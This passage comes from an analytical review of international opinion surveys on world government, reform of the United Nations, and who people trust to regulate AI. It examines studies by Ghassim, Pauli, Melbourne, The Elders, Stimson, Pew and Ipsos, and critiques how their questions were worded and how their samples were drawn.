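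These percentages exclude people who gave no answer, who made up 31% of the sample in the United States. If the same share skipped every version, about 31% of Americans supported the fullest world government, 38% opposed it and 31% did not answer. In Britain, where YouGov offered a "don't know" option, 22% gave no opinion, which reduces the 64% to about 50%. Elsewhere, 1% or fewer did not answer. Ghassim and Pauli see the high American non-response as another sign that the country is unusual, but it could also mean that the questionnaire did not work in the same way everywhere. None of the 2,578 Russians, 1,263 Chinese and 1,034 Indians skipped the question, which is surprising for such an odd subject.

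The ComRes survey covered five of the same countries. In Australia, India and China, support for the fullest world government was within seven points of the support ComRes found for a "supranational organisation" in 2017. In the United States it was 22 points lower (45% against 67%), even though ComRes included undecided respondents when calculating its percentages and Ghassim and Pauli did not. Andreas Bummel argues that a body with binding global powers is a world government under another name. On these figures, that idea seems to trouble Americans much more than Australians or Indians. Ghassim and Pauli point out that American majorities have backed similar proposals, including a "global democracy" with a world parliament and a global government, so the reaction may depend on small differences in wording.

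### Why support differed between countries

Support for the fullest version averaged 66% in richer countries and 72% in poorer ones. It averaged 64% in countries that Freedom House calls free and about 75% in the others. Ghassim and Pauli's summary for the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, gives only 56% for free countries. That figure is weighted by population, and half the people in the free countries surveyed are American.

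The United States has a large effect on the averages even when all countries are weighted equally. Without it, average support in the richer countries would be about 69%, and the gap between them and the poorer countries would halve. The gap between free and less free countries would shrink from about eleven points to about eight.

Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in richer countries fear a world government would redistribute their wealth. If so, the democratic version should divide rich and poor countries more than the "global issues" version does, because poor voters would outnumber rich ones in a global election, and it did. The 2025 survey on a world parliament is also consistent with this explanation. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 18 points among people with above-average incomes, while supporters led by 23 points among those with below-average incomes. Unemployed people fit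 the explanation less well, since they would presumably gain from redistribution, but supporters led by only 2 points among them, compared with 27 points among full-time employees.

Ghassim and Pauli propose that support is higher in less free countries because people with few rights hope to gain some from a world government, while people in free countries fear losing theirs. In the 2025 survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by an average of 4 percentage points in free countries, 16 in partly free ones and 17 in those that were not free. The rise from free to partly free countries fits this explanation. However, if hope were the main reason, support should be greatest where people have the fewest rights, and it was barely higher in countries that were not free than in partly free ones.

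These two explanations are nearly impossible to separate using the 17 countries. The paper divides richer from poorer countries at 20,000 dollars of income per head, and the eight free countries are the seven richer ones and Argentina. Whether freedom or wealth seems to matter more therefore depends entirely on Argentina, where low support could have many causes specific to that country.

National power is a weaker explanation. Ghassim and Pauli argue that citizens of powerful countries have more to lose, which sounds right for the United States and perhaps for Russia. But their index of power puts China well above the United States, and 71% of Chinese respondents supported the fullest version. Two of the index's six components measure population, and they also report that people in more populous countries are keener on a world government. Power and population therefore have opposite effects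 in their statistical models, even though the two measures overlap. Simple average support hardly differs between large and medium-sized countries (69% and 70%). Seventeen countries are too few for firm conclusions about wealth, freedom, power and population all at once.

### Redesigning the United Nations

Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera's *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022) asked people about changes to an existing body, the United Nations, rather than a new world government. In 2019 the three political scientists surveyed 7,610 members of online panels in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and region. They describe the experiment in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*.

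They ran a conjoint experiment in which respondents chose between "alternative United Nations". Each alternative was a random combination of answers to nine questions about how the organisation should work:

- which UN bodies take the important decisions
- how countries or citizens choose the delegates
- how many votes each country has
- which countries, if any, have a veto
- whether democracies have special rights
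- what share of the votes a decision needs
- which decisions bind the members
- how the UN enforces its decisions
- where its money and other resources come from

Suppose one proposal has an elected chamber and binding environmental rules, while the other has neither but gives India a veto. Researchers can learn little from a single choice between them about why the person made it. Over thousands of choices the other features even out, and researchers can compare how often people choose proposals with and without an elected chamber. A feature's marginal mean is how often, on average, people choose proposals that have it. When people pick one of two proposals, the overall average is 50%, so a feature with a marginal mean above that makes a proposal more attractive than usual.

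Respondents wanted the UN to be able to bind its members on important economic and environmental matters, as well as on peace and security, where the Security Council already can. In all six countries, the least popular option was a UN whose decisions would bind only the members that accepted them. Respondents also preferred a UN with a second chamber of national parliamentarians to the present arrangement, in which only governments sit in the main bodies, and they liked a directly elected second chamber best.

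In LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* (2022), Koenig-Archibugi said the results disprove the view that publics are hostile to international institutions. This slightly overstates the findings, because every option in the experiment was a version of the UN, and even respondents who wanted to leave the UN had to pick one. Respondents' dislike of voluntary decisions is better evidence for his claim, because someone hostile to the UN would presumably choose the weakest version on offer.

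The paper's summary, that people support "increasing, or at least maintaining" the UN's authority, also combines two rather different opinions, so a government that wants to leave the UN unchanged could cite it in good faith.

Self-interest was most obvious on vetoes. Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to favour keeping their own governments' veto, while those in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. This is more convincing evidence than the country averages on world government that national power matters, because the veto is a specific privilege that some respondents' countries have and others lack. On average, however, respondents did not want to abolish vetoes, and both groups favoured giving them to other major countries. That would make it harder for the UN to pass the binding decisions they also wanted.

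Political values made less difference than one might expect. People with permissive views on same-sex relationships opposed purely voluntary decisions more strongly than people with negative views did, but both groups opposed them.

### Whether people find the present system undemocratic

In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim (2024) examined whether people want elections to global bodies because they think the existing bodies are undemocratic. He surveyed the same 17 countries and used the definition of democracy from the world government experiment. He asked some respondents about "international organizations" like the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization, and others about "world politics" in general.

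About 64% of respondents called international organisations at least rather democratic, ranging from 50% in Canada to 81% in India. Fewer said the same of world politics (49% in the 2019 round and 54% in 2021). When Ghassim asked respondents to compare international organisations with specific kinds of democracies, more rated them below "advanced democracies like Germany" than above, but majorities rated them above "developing democracies like South Africa". In countries that are not fully free, 63% thought international organisations were more democratic than their own country, which makes it more plausible that some people there would expect a world government to improve their rights.

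The answers changed when Ghassim avoided the word "democratic". In 2021, 73% said citizens like themselves had little opportunity to influence international organisations, ranging from 42% in Egypt to 95% in Hungary. Yet 58% thought these organisations' policies benefited them. People who saw such benefits were more likely to call the organisations democratic, and this link was stronger than the one for people who felt able to influence them. Many respondents apparently use "democratic" to mean something like "good for people like me". Respondents may also have read the word this way in the world government experiment, where they could easily skim the definition provided.

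Ghassim then tested whether two texts would change people's minds. One random group read about three arrangements that scholars often criticise: World Bank votes that depend on money, the five vetoes in the Security Council, and the World Health Organization's sources of funding. Another read that some people consider international organisations undemocratic because the public has no part in them, while others consider them democratic because national governments represent their citizens. Neither text had a detectable effect on average opinion across the countries.

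Ghassim concludes that opinions on this subject are fairly stable. The result for the facts about votes, vetoes and funding gives that conclusion some support, although there were only three facts and some respondents may have known them already. The result for the two arguments is less informative because everyone in that group read both sides, and Ghassim acknowledges that the arguments may have cancelled out. Nobody read only the criticism, so a one-sided campaign against the UN, or for it, might still change opinions.

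### Powers, elections and newness

These three studies are not fully independent. Ghassim wrote or co-wrote all three, and the 2019 fieldwork came from a collaboration with Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera. The world government study had 41,968 respondents in its main rounds and the study of perceived democracy had 41,966, so the respondents are almost certainly the same people. If members of these panels favour international cooperation more than the general public does, the results of both studies will be biased.

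None of the experiments varied whether the proposed body was new or already existed. Every version of the world government would have been new, and every alternative in the conjoint experiment was a reformed UN. To measure the appeal of a new body, a researcher would have to describe the same powers and elections to all respondents, but tell half that the UN would have them and half that a new organisation would.

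Still, the American results suggest that support depends on more than whether a body is new. All three proposals were for new bodies, but 30% of Americans supported an unspecified world government, 45% a democratic one limited to global issues, and 67% ComRes's supranational organisation. Different pollsters and ways of handling "don't know" answers may explain some of this 37-point spread, but not the 15-point gap between the two world governments, which Ghassim and Pauli tested in the same experiment.

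People also preferred elected representatives both in a world government and at the UN, and they accepted binding powers for both. Most thought international organisations were fairly democratic and did them some good, so there is little sign that they want a new body because they have given up on the old ones.

Whether people care more about powers or about democratic control is less clear. Ghassim and Koenig-Archibugi's *What Global Governance Do the People Want?*, an early summary of the UN project, noted that no existing study had examined how views on binding decisions relate to views on democratic control. In the world government experiment, adding elections to a government with power over global issues raised support by only two points, from 67% to 69%. The effect may have been small because the promise that national governments would keep control of everything else had already reassured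 most of the people who could be reassured.

Approval of binding powers may also depend on whom people expect them to bind. Respondents in China, Russia and the United States wanted the UN to make more binding decisions but wanted their own governments to keep the veto. In the ComRes survey, some supporters of the new organisation were unwilling to let their country give up any sovereignty.

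## Multi-country polls on international rules for AI and other global threats

Around the end of 2024, researchers at the University of Melbourne asked people in 47 countries who should regulate AI. International law was the most popular answer, ahead of national governments, the AI industry and a dedicated AI regulator. But people could approve of as many options as they liked, and most approved of several.

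### International law on a list of regulators

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study, but the university researchers ran the survey independently. KPMG sells advice on managing AI and could profit from new rules, though it does not campaign for international institutions.

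Respondents said how far they agreed with the statement "I think AI systems should be regulated by" each of five possible regulators. The table gives the results in percentages. "Agree" includes people who only somewhat agreed.

| AI systems should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76 | 15 | 9 |
| Co-regulation by industry, government and regulators | 71 | 17 | 12 |
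| The government and/or existing regulators | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64 | 21 | 15 |

Support for international law ranged from 60% to 86% across the 47 countries, and it was the most widely supported option in most of them. It may not have been in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI. KPMG's (2025) summary for China says that people expect co-regulation with industry, government oversight and an independent regulator, and its summary for the United States lists government regulation, co-regulation and existing regulators. Neither mentions international law, although KPMG's Australian summary does, and at least 60% of respondents in both China and the United States supported it.

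"International law and regulation" is also much broader than an international organisation, since it covers both a treaty that each state enforces at home, such as the Council of Europe's, and a global agency with its own inspectors. Only the "dedicated, independent AI regulator" option sounded like a new body, and the wording did not specify whether it would be national or international.

That independent regulator had five points less support than "the government and/or existing regulators". This is only weak evidence that people prefer existing bodies, because opposition to the two was almost equal and the independent regulator mainly drew more neutral answers. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. 74% said an assurance from "an independent third party" would, compared with between 82% and 86% for seven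 other safeguards. Perhaps people find it hard to be enthusiastic about an unnamed independent body.

Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Most were therefore not answering about AI in general, and about half were judging whether international law should govern medical or personnel software. Respondents' most common worries were cybersecurity and the loss of human contact. Someone who wants international privacy rules for hospital software may not want a global agency to control the most capable AI models, so the 76% is weak evidence of how people view AI as a catastrophic risk.

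Most respondents (83%) were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% were aware of any, although the EU had adopted its AI Act a few months earlier. Very few of the Czechs who wanted international regulation can therefore have known that some was coming.

### Why almost every option wins a majority

The five "agree" figures add up to 345%, so the average respondent agreed to about three and a half of the five regulators. Someone who wants AI regulated but doesn't much mind who does it can agree to all five, which raises every figure in the table.

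At least 45% of respondents must have agreed with regulation both under international law and by their own government (76 + 69 − 100). At least 41% must have agreed with both international law and regulation by the industry itself, although the two are hard to reconcile for anyone who wants international law to restrain the industry.

Respondents could approve more than one option, so the figures do not show which regulator they would pick if they could have only one. The four options other than international law received 269 approvals per 100 respondents, so every supporter of international law could have preferred one of them.

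The question also implied that somebody should regulate AI. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether regulation was needed at all, 70% said yes, six points fewer than wanted AI regulated by international law. The gap was larger in India, where only 48% thought regulation was needed but at least 60% agreed with regulation by international law, so at least 12% approved of international regulation without agreeing that AI needed regulating. Most Indian respondents also said there was already too much regulation of AI.

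Some of these people may reasonably have understood the question as "if someone has to regulate AI, who should it be?" Others probably agreed with whatever they saw. Neither group's approval is a demand for international rules.

Acquiescence should raise all five figures by similar amounts, though, so the order of the options is more informative than their levels. International law had the most supporters and the fewest opponents, half as many as the industry. Part of its lead may come from being the most abstract option. Respondents know their own government, and two in five had little confidence that it would develop and use AI in the public's interest. International law has no leader whom respondents might dislike, and most people could not name a time when it failed to regulate AI.

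The same team had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In those countries, 71% thought AI regulation was needed, both then and two years later. Over the same period, the share who believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% overall, and from 71% to 44% in Brazil. Support for regulation may not have risen because most of those who became worried already wanted it, or because a general question about whether AI needs any regulation is too easy to agree with to detect the growing worry.

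### AI beside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons

In August 2024, The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, paid for a poll on four global threats. *Existential threats*, the group's summary of the results, gives the answers of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, though the national samples it lists add up to only 10,452. The Elders campaigns for governments to cooperate on these threats, so it had an interest in finding that the public agrees. Portland, a communications consultancy, managed the fieldwork.

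| Threat | How many see a threat | What respondents supported |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 76% | More ambition from their own government (74%); a UN fund for countries that suffer climate damage (75%) |
| Pandemics | 71% | An international treaty to manage future pandemics (77%) |
| Artificial intelligence | 60% | More international governance of AI (65%) |
| Nuclear weapons | 58% (see them as a source of insecurity) | Total nuclear disarmament (69%) |

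AI had the lowest support for international action, even though the AI proposal was the vaguest of the four and so presumably the easiest to accept. The most likely explanation is that fewer people saw AI as a threat than saw climate change or pandemics as one. AI had similarly ranked below war as a threat in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2018 survey. For climate change, pandemics and AI, support for international action was within six percentage points of the share who saw a significant threat. Nuclear weapons are harder to compare because the question on them was about insecurity rather than threat.

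Respondents were far more worried about particular effects of AI than about AI as a whole. Eighty-one percent feared job losses from automation and 80% feared cyberattacks using AI, so at least a fifth of the sample worried about jobs without calling AI a significant threat. Many of the 65% may therefore have wanted international governance to protect jobs, though most proposals for a global AI body have other purposes. Twenty-nine percent said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI.

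Nothing in the poll suggests that people saw national and international action as alternatives. On climate change, the share who wanted their own government to do more was almost identical to the share who approved of a UN fund. The same could well be true of AI, since so many of the Melbourne respondents supported a role for both their own government and international law.

A poll from early 2023 asked people to choose between national and international action on issues other than AI. *Global Governance Survey 2023* (Charney, 2023) reports online interviews with 4,800 people, 400 in each of the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that promotes stronger global institutions, published the results with funding from the Robert Bosch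 Foundation.

When asked whether their country should work with international organisations or act alone, 71% of respondents chose international organisations for peace and security and for climate change, 66% for pandemics and 60% for human rights. Support for international cooperation was lower on pandemics than on climate change in this poll, but slightly higher in the poll for The Elders. Differences of a few points between threats probably depend more on the exact proposal people are asked about than on the threat.

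The samples of 400 have a margin of error of about five points, but Charney weighted them by education, which matters a great deal in poorer countries. After weighting, college graduates made up 15% of the Indian sample and 9% of the Chinese sample, compared with 87% and 76% in the Melbourne survey. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries on their main measures persisted when they controlled for age and education, but their Indian and Chinese percentages still mostly reflect graduates' views.

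Charney's closest question to AI was about "autonomous killer drones", which fire without a human pulling the trigger. Overall, 69% of respondents said that using them should count as a war crime and 22% disagreed. The weapon's name makes that answer more likely. Some respondents also may not have read the items carefully, since 19% overall and 36% in Japan disagreed that rape and sexual violence by soldiers was a war crime. Charney suggests that the Japanese answers may reflect nationalist feeling about the Second World War, but inattention is at least as plausible.

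### An existing court and a new one

Charney also asked respondents whether their country should help bring suspected war criminals to the International Criminal Court, which has operated in The Hague since 2002, and whether the world should create a new international court for corruption cases that national courts do not handle. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| | Cooperate with the existing court | Create an anti-corruption court |
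|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | 87 |
| Brazil | 79 | 80 |
| South Africa | 78 | 81 |
| Britain | 78 | 73 |
| India | 75 | 74 |
| Germany | 71 | 72 |
| Canada | 69 | 67 |
| United States | 66 | 61 |
| Italy | 66 | 70 |
| France | 65 | 75 |
| Japan | 59 | 57 |
| Russia | 45 | 53 |
| All | 70 | 70 |

Overall support was the same for both courts, which suggests that being new did not greatly help or hurt an institution's appeal. It does not prove that people are indifferent between old and new institutions, because the courts have different jobs. Support for the two courts was also strongly correlated across countries (0.91). Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, may partly explain this, as in the ComRes survey.

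Giving an existing organisation more authority was less popular than giving it new facilities and money. Of those polled, 67% would give the World Health Organization greater powers once it had declared a global health emergency, and 23% would not. Early warning systems, vaccine factories and an emergency fund each had 74% to 78% support and 13% to 17% opposition.

People's views of an international organisation may reveal little about what they want such organisations to do. Only 17% of Russians had a favourable view of the UN and 62% had an unfavourable one, yet most Russians preferred working with international organisations to acting alone on all four issues in the survey. They may have had other organisations in mind, or thought that a UN they disliked was better than nothing.

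Charney concludes that the public is "ahead of their leaders" on global governance, partly because 64% of respondents scored in the upper half of a 15-question scale. That figure deserves little weight because the scale's midpoint has no particular meaning, and one of the questions was whether respondents would help their country's greatest enemy fight off an invasion from outer space.

### Adding a drawback

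Support was much lower when Charney gave people a reason to say no. In one question, Charney asked about the Loss and Damage Fund, which governments had agreed to in principle in November 2022 to compensate developing countries for the effects of global warming. Respondents could call it a good idea, because rich countries had emitted most of the carbon, or a bad idea, because rich countries had too many other commitments. Of those asked, 47% called it a good idea, 29% called it a bad idea and 24% didn't know.

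Eighteen months later, The Elders found that 75% supported the fund. The difference in countries polled can explain at most part of the gap. The United States, Brazil, India and South Africa were in both polls. In Charney's survey, support was at most 49% in the United States and at most 61% in the other three, so the average for the four was no higher than 58%. The Elders' figure is an average over five samples of similar size, from those four countries and Indonesia. Even if every Indonesian respondent had supported the fund, average support in the other four would have been about 69%.

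That leaves a gap of at least ten points. Charney's counterargument and the ease of saying "don't know" are more likely to explain it than a change in opinion in the meantime.

Support for binding rules fell even further when Charney asked people to choose between them and a voluntary system. Asked about separate climate proposals, 68% wanted the International Court of Justice to specify a duty for countries to act and to compensate victims, and 69% would make deliberate or lasting environmental damage across borders an international crime. But when asked whether voluntary national pledges or mandatory limits were the better way to cut emissions, 43% chose mandatory limits, 41% voluntary pledges, and 16% had no opinion.

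In China, India and South Africa, majorities preferred the voluntary approach. China and South Africa also had the highest support for a new anti-corruption court, so support for an international institution did not always come with support for binding rules. Self-interest may be part of the reason, since mandatory limits could be costly for countries that expect rapid economic growth.

This seems to conflict with the conjoint experiment on the UN, in which Chinese and Indian respondents disliked decisions that would bind only the countries that accepted them. The results may differ because of what the options implied about other countries. Charney described voluntary pledges as the only way to get the whole world to act, and mandatory limits as something to require even if some countries rejected them. A respondent could favour binding rules in principle but choose pledges for fear that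 large emitters would stay out.

A treaty on AI would have the same drawback if the United States or China refused to join. Gillespie and colleagues did not ask people to weigh international law on AI against that possibility or any other drawback. Their 76% can therefore be compared with the 69% who would make environmental damage an international crime, but not with the 43% who chose mandatory limits over voluntary ones.

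## Pew's 25-country survey of trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center, a Washington polling organisation that takes no policy positions, asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to regulate AI. Across the countries, the median share who trusted each was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The Melbourne researchers asked about types of regulator, such as "international law", rather than particular countries or blocs.

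### The samples and the question

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, about 1,200 per country, conducted between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Interviewers telephoned people in Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and spoke to people face to face in Latin America, Africa, India, Indonesia, Israel and Turkey. Australians answered mostly online, through a panel recruited by probability sampling. In the United States, 3,605 members of Pew's panel, which it recruits from randomly chosen home addresses, answered between 24 and 30 March.

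These samples include people whom online panels mostly miss. For example, 49% of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians and 35% of Indians said they had heard nothing at all about AI.

Pew asked respondents how much they trusted each of several "countries and organizations" to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "no trust at all" or "not sure". Poushter and colleagues count the first two answers as trust, and most of those answers were "some". The median share with "a lot" of trust was 17% for people's own country, 12% for the EU, 10% for the United States and 8% for China.

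The table shows the percentage of respondents in each country who had a lot of trust or some trust to regulate AI in each of the powers listed. It starts with the countries where trust in the EU was highest relative to trust in the respondents' own country.

| | Own country | EU | United States | China | Not sure about the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 12 |
| Greece (EU member) | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 4 |
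| Spain (EU member) | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 | 10 |
| Italy (EU member) | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 | 15 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 | 22 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 | 37 |
| Germany (EU member) | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 | 8 |
| France (EU member) | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 7 |
| Hungary (EU member) | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 | 9 |
| Netherlands (EU member) | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 | 9 |
| Sweden (EU member) | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
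| Britain | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 | 16 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 | 16 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 24 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 34 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 | 18 |
| Poland (EU member) | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 | 10 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 24 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 | 21 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 | 13 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 | 10 |
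| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 | 20 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 | 13 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 17 |

### How large the EU's lead is

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute, uses these medians to claim that people "globally" trust the EU more than the United States or China. This is true of the median country, but the EU's 16-point lead over the United States depends heavily on the choice of countries and the method of combining their results.

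| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| Average of the 25 countries | 55 | 50 | 42 | 31 |
| Average of the 16 countries outside the EU | 57 | 48 | 46 | 34 |
| All 25 countries, weighted by population (approximate) | 67 | 47 | 52 | 33 |

A simple average halves the EU's lead over the United States to eight points. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, and without them the lead is only two points. Weighting by population puts the United States ahead, because India has about two-fifths of the combined population and Indians trusted the United States far more than the EU. Without India, the EU leads again, by about 49% to 44%.

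China comes last by every method, but more people in Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico trusted China than trusted the United States or the EU.

### Trust in one's own country

Indians had by far the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, with 89% trusting it and 71% having a lot of trust. Israel had the next highest share with a lot of trust, at 39%.

In India, 89% of respondents trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 46% said they had heard even a little about it. At least 43% (89 − 46) therefore trusted India to regulate AI although they had either heard nothing about it or not said whether they had. Interviewers had given them a one-sentence definition of AI, but that is not enough to judge a country's competence at regulating it. These respondents were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government, and would have said much the same about any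 other technology.

In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did so, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans about their confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI, and Democrats were again more sceptical than Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal, which implies that Republicans were more sceptical before and suggests that many Americans answer according to who is president.

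Greeks had the least trust in their own country, at 22%. They had more trust in the EU (38%), the United States (37%) and China (34%). Trust in the EU was lower in Greece than in any of the other eight member states surveyed, so the EU's 16-point lead over Greece reflects Greeks' unusually low trust in their own country.

More people also trusted the EU than their own country to regulate AI in Nigeria, Spain, Italy, Kenya, Japan and Germany, though the leads of one point in Germany and two in Japan are too small to mean much. In Nigeria and Kenya, as in Greece, the EU, the United States and China were each trusted by more people than their own country was. Spain and Italy are the only countries where people clearly trusted the EU more than their own country but did not also trust both the United States and China more.

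Between 72% and 79% of Nigerians trusted each of the foreign powers to regulate AI, but only 46% trusted Nigeria, so many of them were clearly distinguishing between the options rather than agreeing out of habit.

### EU members and everyone else

The median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI was 54% across the nine member states and 48% across the other 16 countries. People outside the EU were mainly less sure about it, rather than more distrustful. The median share answering "not sure" was 9% in member states and about 18% elsewhere, while the median share who distrusted the EU was about the same in both groups (34% and 32%). If people who gave no opinion are excluded, the medians for trust are almost identical, at 62% and 63%.

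Excluding respondents who were not sure makes a large difference in Japan. Only 43% of all Japanese respondents trusted the EU to regulate AI, but 37% were not sure and 21% distrusted it. Among those with an opinion, 67% trusted the EU and 51% trusted Japan.

Britain left the EU in 2020, but 56% of Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI, a larger share than in France, Italy, Greece, Poland or Sweden. About the same share of Britons trusted their own country to regulate it.

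In the nine EU members surveyed, people who lived in countries with more trust in their own country to regulate AI also tended to trust the EU more, with a country-level correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.36 among the other 16 countries. Germans and Dutch people may expect public authorities to work, and Greeks and Italians may not. People in the EU may also see its rules and their own country's as parts of one system.

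### Who trusts which power

People were much more likely to trust a power to regulate AI if they had a favourable view of it in general. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures were 57% and 12% for the United States, and 55% and 21% for China.

Age made the most difference to views of China. Adults under 35 were more likely than those over 50 to trust China to regulate AI in 19 of the 25 countries. In Spain, 54% of the younger group did, compared with 21% of the older group. Younger adults were also more likely to trust the United States, but in only ten countries. Part of the gap on China arises because older people in several countries were more often unsure. Young adults in most countries also like China better in general, so the gap may have little to do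 with AI.

In 15 countries, people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia, where 53% of those on the right and 15% of those on the left trusted it. Turkey was the only country where the left trusted it more. People on the left tended to trust the EU more than people on the right did. In the Netherlands, 85% of those on the left trusted it, compared with 61% on the right.

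Right-wing populist parties in Europe usually campaign against the power of the EU, and people who liked these parties were less likely than others to trust it to regulate AI. In the case of Alternative for Germany, 43% of those who liked the party trusted the EU, against 78% of those who did not. That gap of 35 points compares with 12 to 21 points for the eight other parties that Poushter and colleagues list. Even so, 60% of those who liked the Dutch Party for Freedom trusted the EU on AI.

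Supporters of most of these parties were also more likely than other people to trust the United States, even though a German, for example, can vote in EU elections but not in American ones. Party loyalties and feelings about Trump, who had just taken office, therefore probably explain more of the difference than objections to outsiders making rules for their country.

In 19 countries, better-educated people were more likely to trust the EU. In Britain, 67% of those with education beyond secondary school trusted it, compared with 49% of others. An online survey with too many graduates would therefore tend to exaggerate support for the EU.

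People who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to have more trust in every power to regulate it. In Greece, 62% of the excited group trusted the EU, compared with 30% of the concerned group. For trust in Greece itself, the figures were 51% and 16%. Many of the people with the least trust were worried about AI. They may want strict rules but doubt that anyone will enforce them, so low trust in a regulator is a poor sign that someone wants less regulation.

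### What the list of options leaves out

Pew's question mentioned "organizations", but the EU was the only one listed. The options did not include the UN or any new body that might be created, so the survey can't show whether people would prefer a global body to a national or regional one, or a new body to an existing one.

The UN might well have been trusted more than the EU had Pew asked about it. In the 2017 ComRes survey, more people were confident in the UN than in regional bodies such as the EU, though that question was not about AI and opinion of the UN may have changed since.

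Pew also did not specify whose AI each power would regulate, which matters most outside the EU. A Brazilian could believe that the EU regulates AI well in Europe and still oppose it regulating AI in Brazil. The word "effectively" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because someone might expect China to regulate AI effectively but dislike how it would do so.

This makes it hard to interpret why people outside Europe trust the EU. They may trust it because it is a supranational body with no single country in charge, or they may see it as a third power that is useful mainly because it is neither American nor Chinese.

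In the 14 surveyed countries outside Europe and the United States, the EU was trusted more than both the United States and China only in Canada, Australia, Japan and Turkey. It was the least trusted of the three in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. This suggests that the EU's being supranational was not a major attraction, since if it were, the EU should usually have beaten the other two, which are single states.

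The results from Canada and Australia fit well with the idea of the EU as a third power. In each country, nearly three-fifths of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, while about a third trusted the United States and about a sixth trusted China. Both countries are rich democracies and American allies, and their people may have been looking for another friendly power during the first months of Trump's second term.

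Across the 15 countries outside both the EU and the United States, those with more trust in one tended to have more trust in the other, with a correlation of 0.58. We would expect the opposite if people outside Europe turned to the EU because they distrusted the United States, so that explanation does not fit most of the other countries. In Nigeria and Kenya especially, people seem to have trusted powerful foreigners in general.

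### A second measure of trust in governments

The *AI Index* also includes a much lower figure for Americans' trust in their own government. Only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in 30 countries. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. These figures are no newer than Pew's, although Stanford HAI published them in 2026. The polling company Ipsos (2025) collected them online from 23,216 adults under 75 between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

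Pew surveyed Americans during the same fortnight, and 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI. In five other countries, a smaller share trusted their own country to do so. One likely reason for the difference between the two surveys is that Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", while Pew named only the country. Patriotic Americans who dislike their government could easily trust "the United States". The results of a later Pew survey are consistent with this explanation. Pew named the government in February 2026, and 67% of Americans lacked confidence in it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), whereas 47% had distrusted "the United States" in March 2025. Opinion may also have changed in those 11 months.

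The two surveys' results also differed in many other countries. Ipsos's figure was 24 points lower than Pew's in both Canada (40% against 64%) and India (65% against 89%), but 17 points higher in Mexico (67% against 50%) and 28 points higher in Argentina (61% against 33%). The correlation between the two sets of figures was only 0.32 across the 21 countries in both surveys.

Some respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may have raised Ipsos's figures in some countries, and in Latin America the people Ipsos reached online may also have differed from those Pew interviewed in person. Whatever the reasons, rankings of countries by trust in their own government on AI are unreliable. The finding that a majority trust their own government is only slightly more reliable. Pew found majorities in 16 of its 25 countries, and Ipsos in 14 of its 30.

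### American and Chinese AI in 2026

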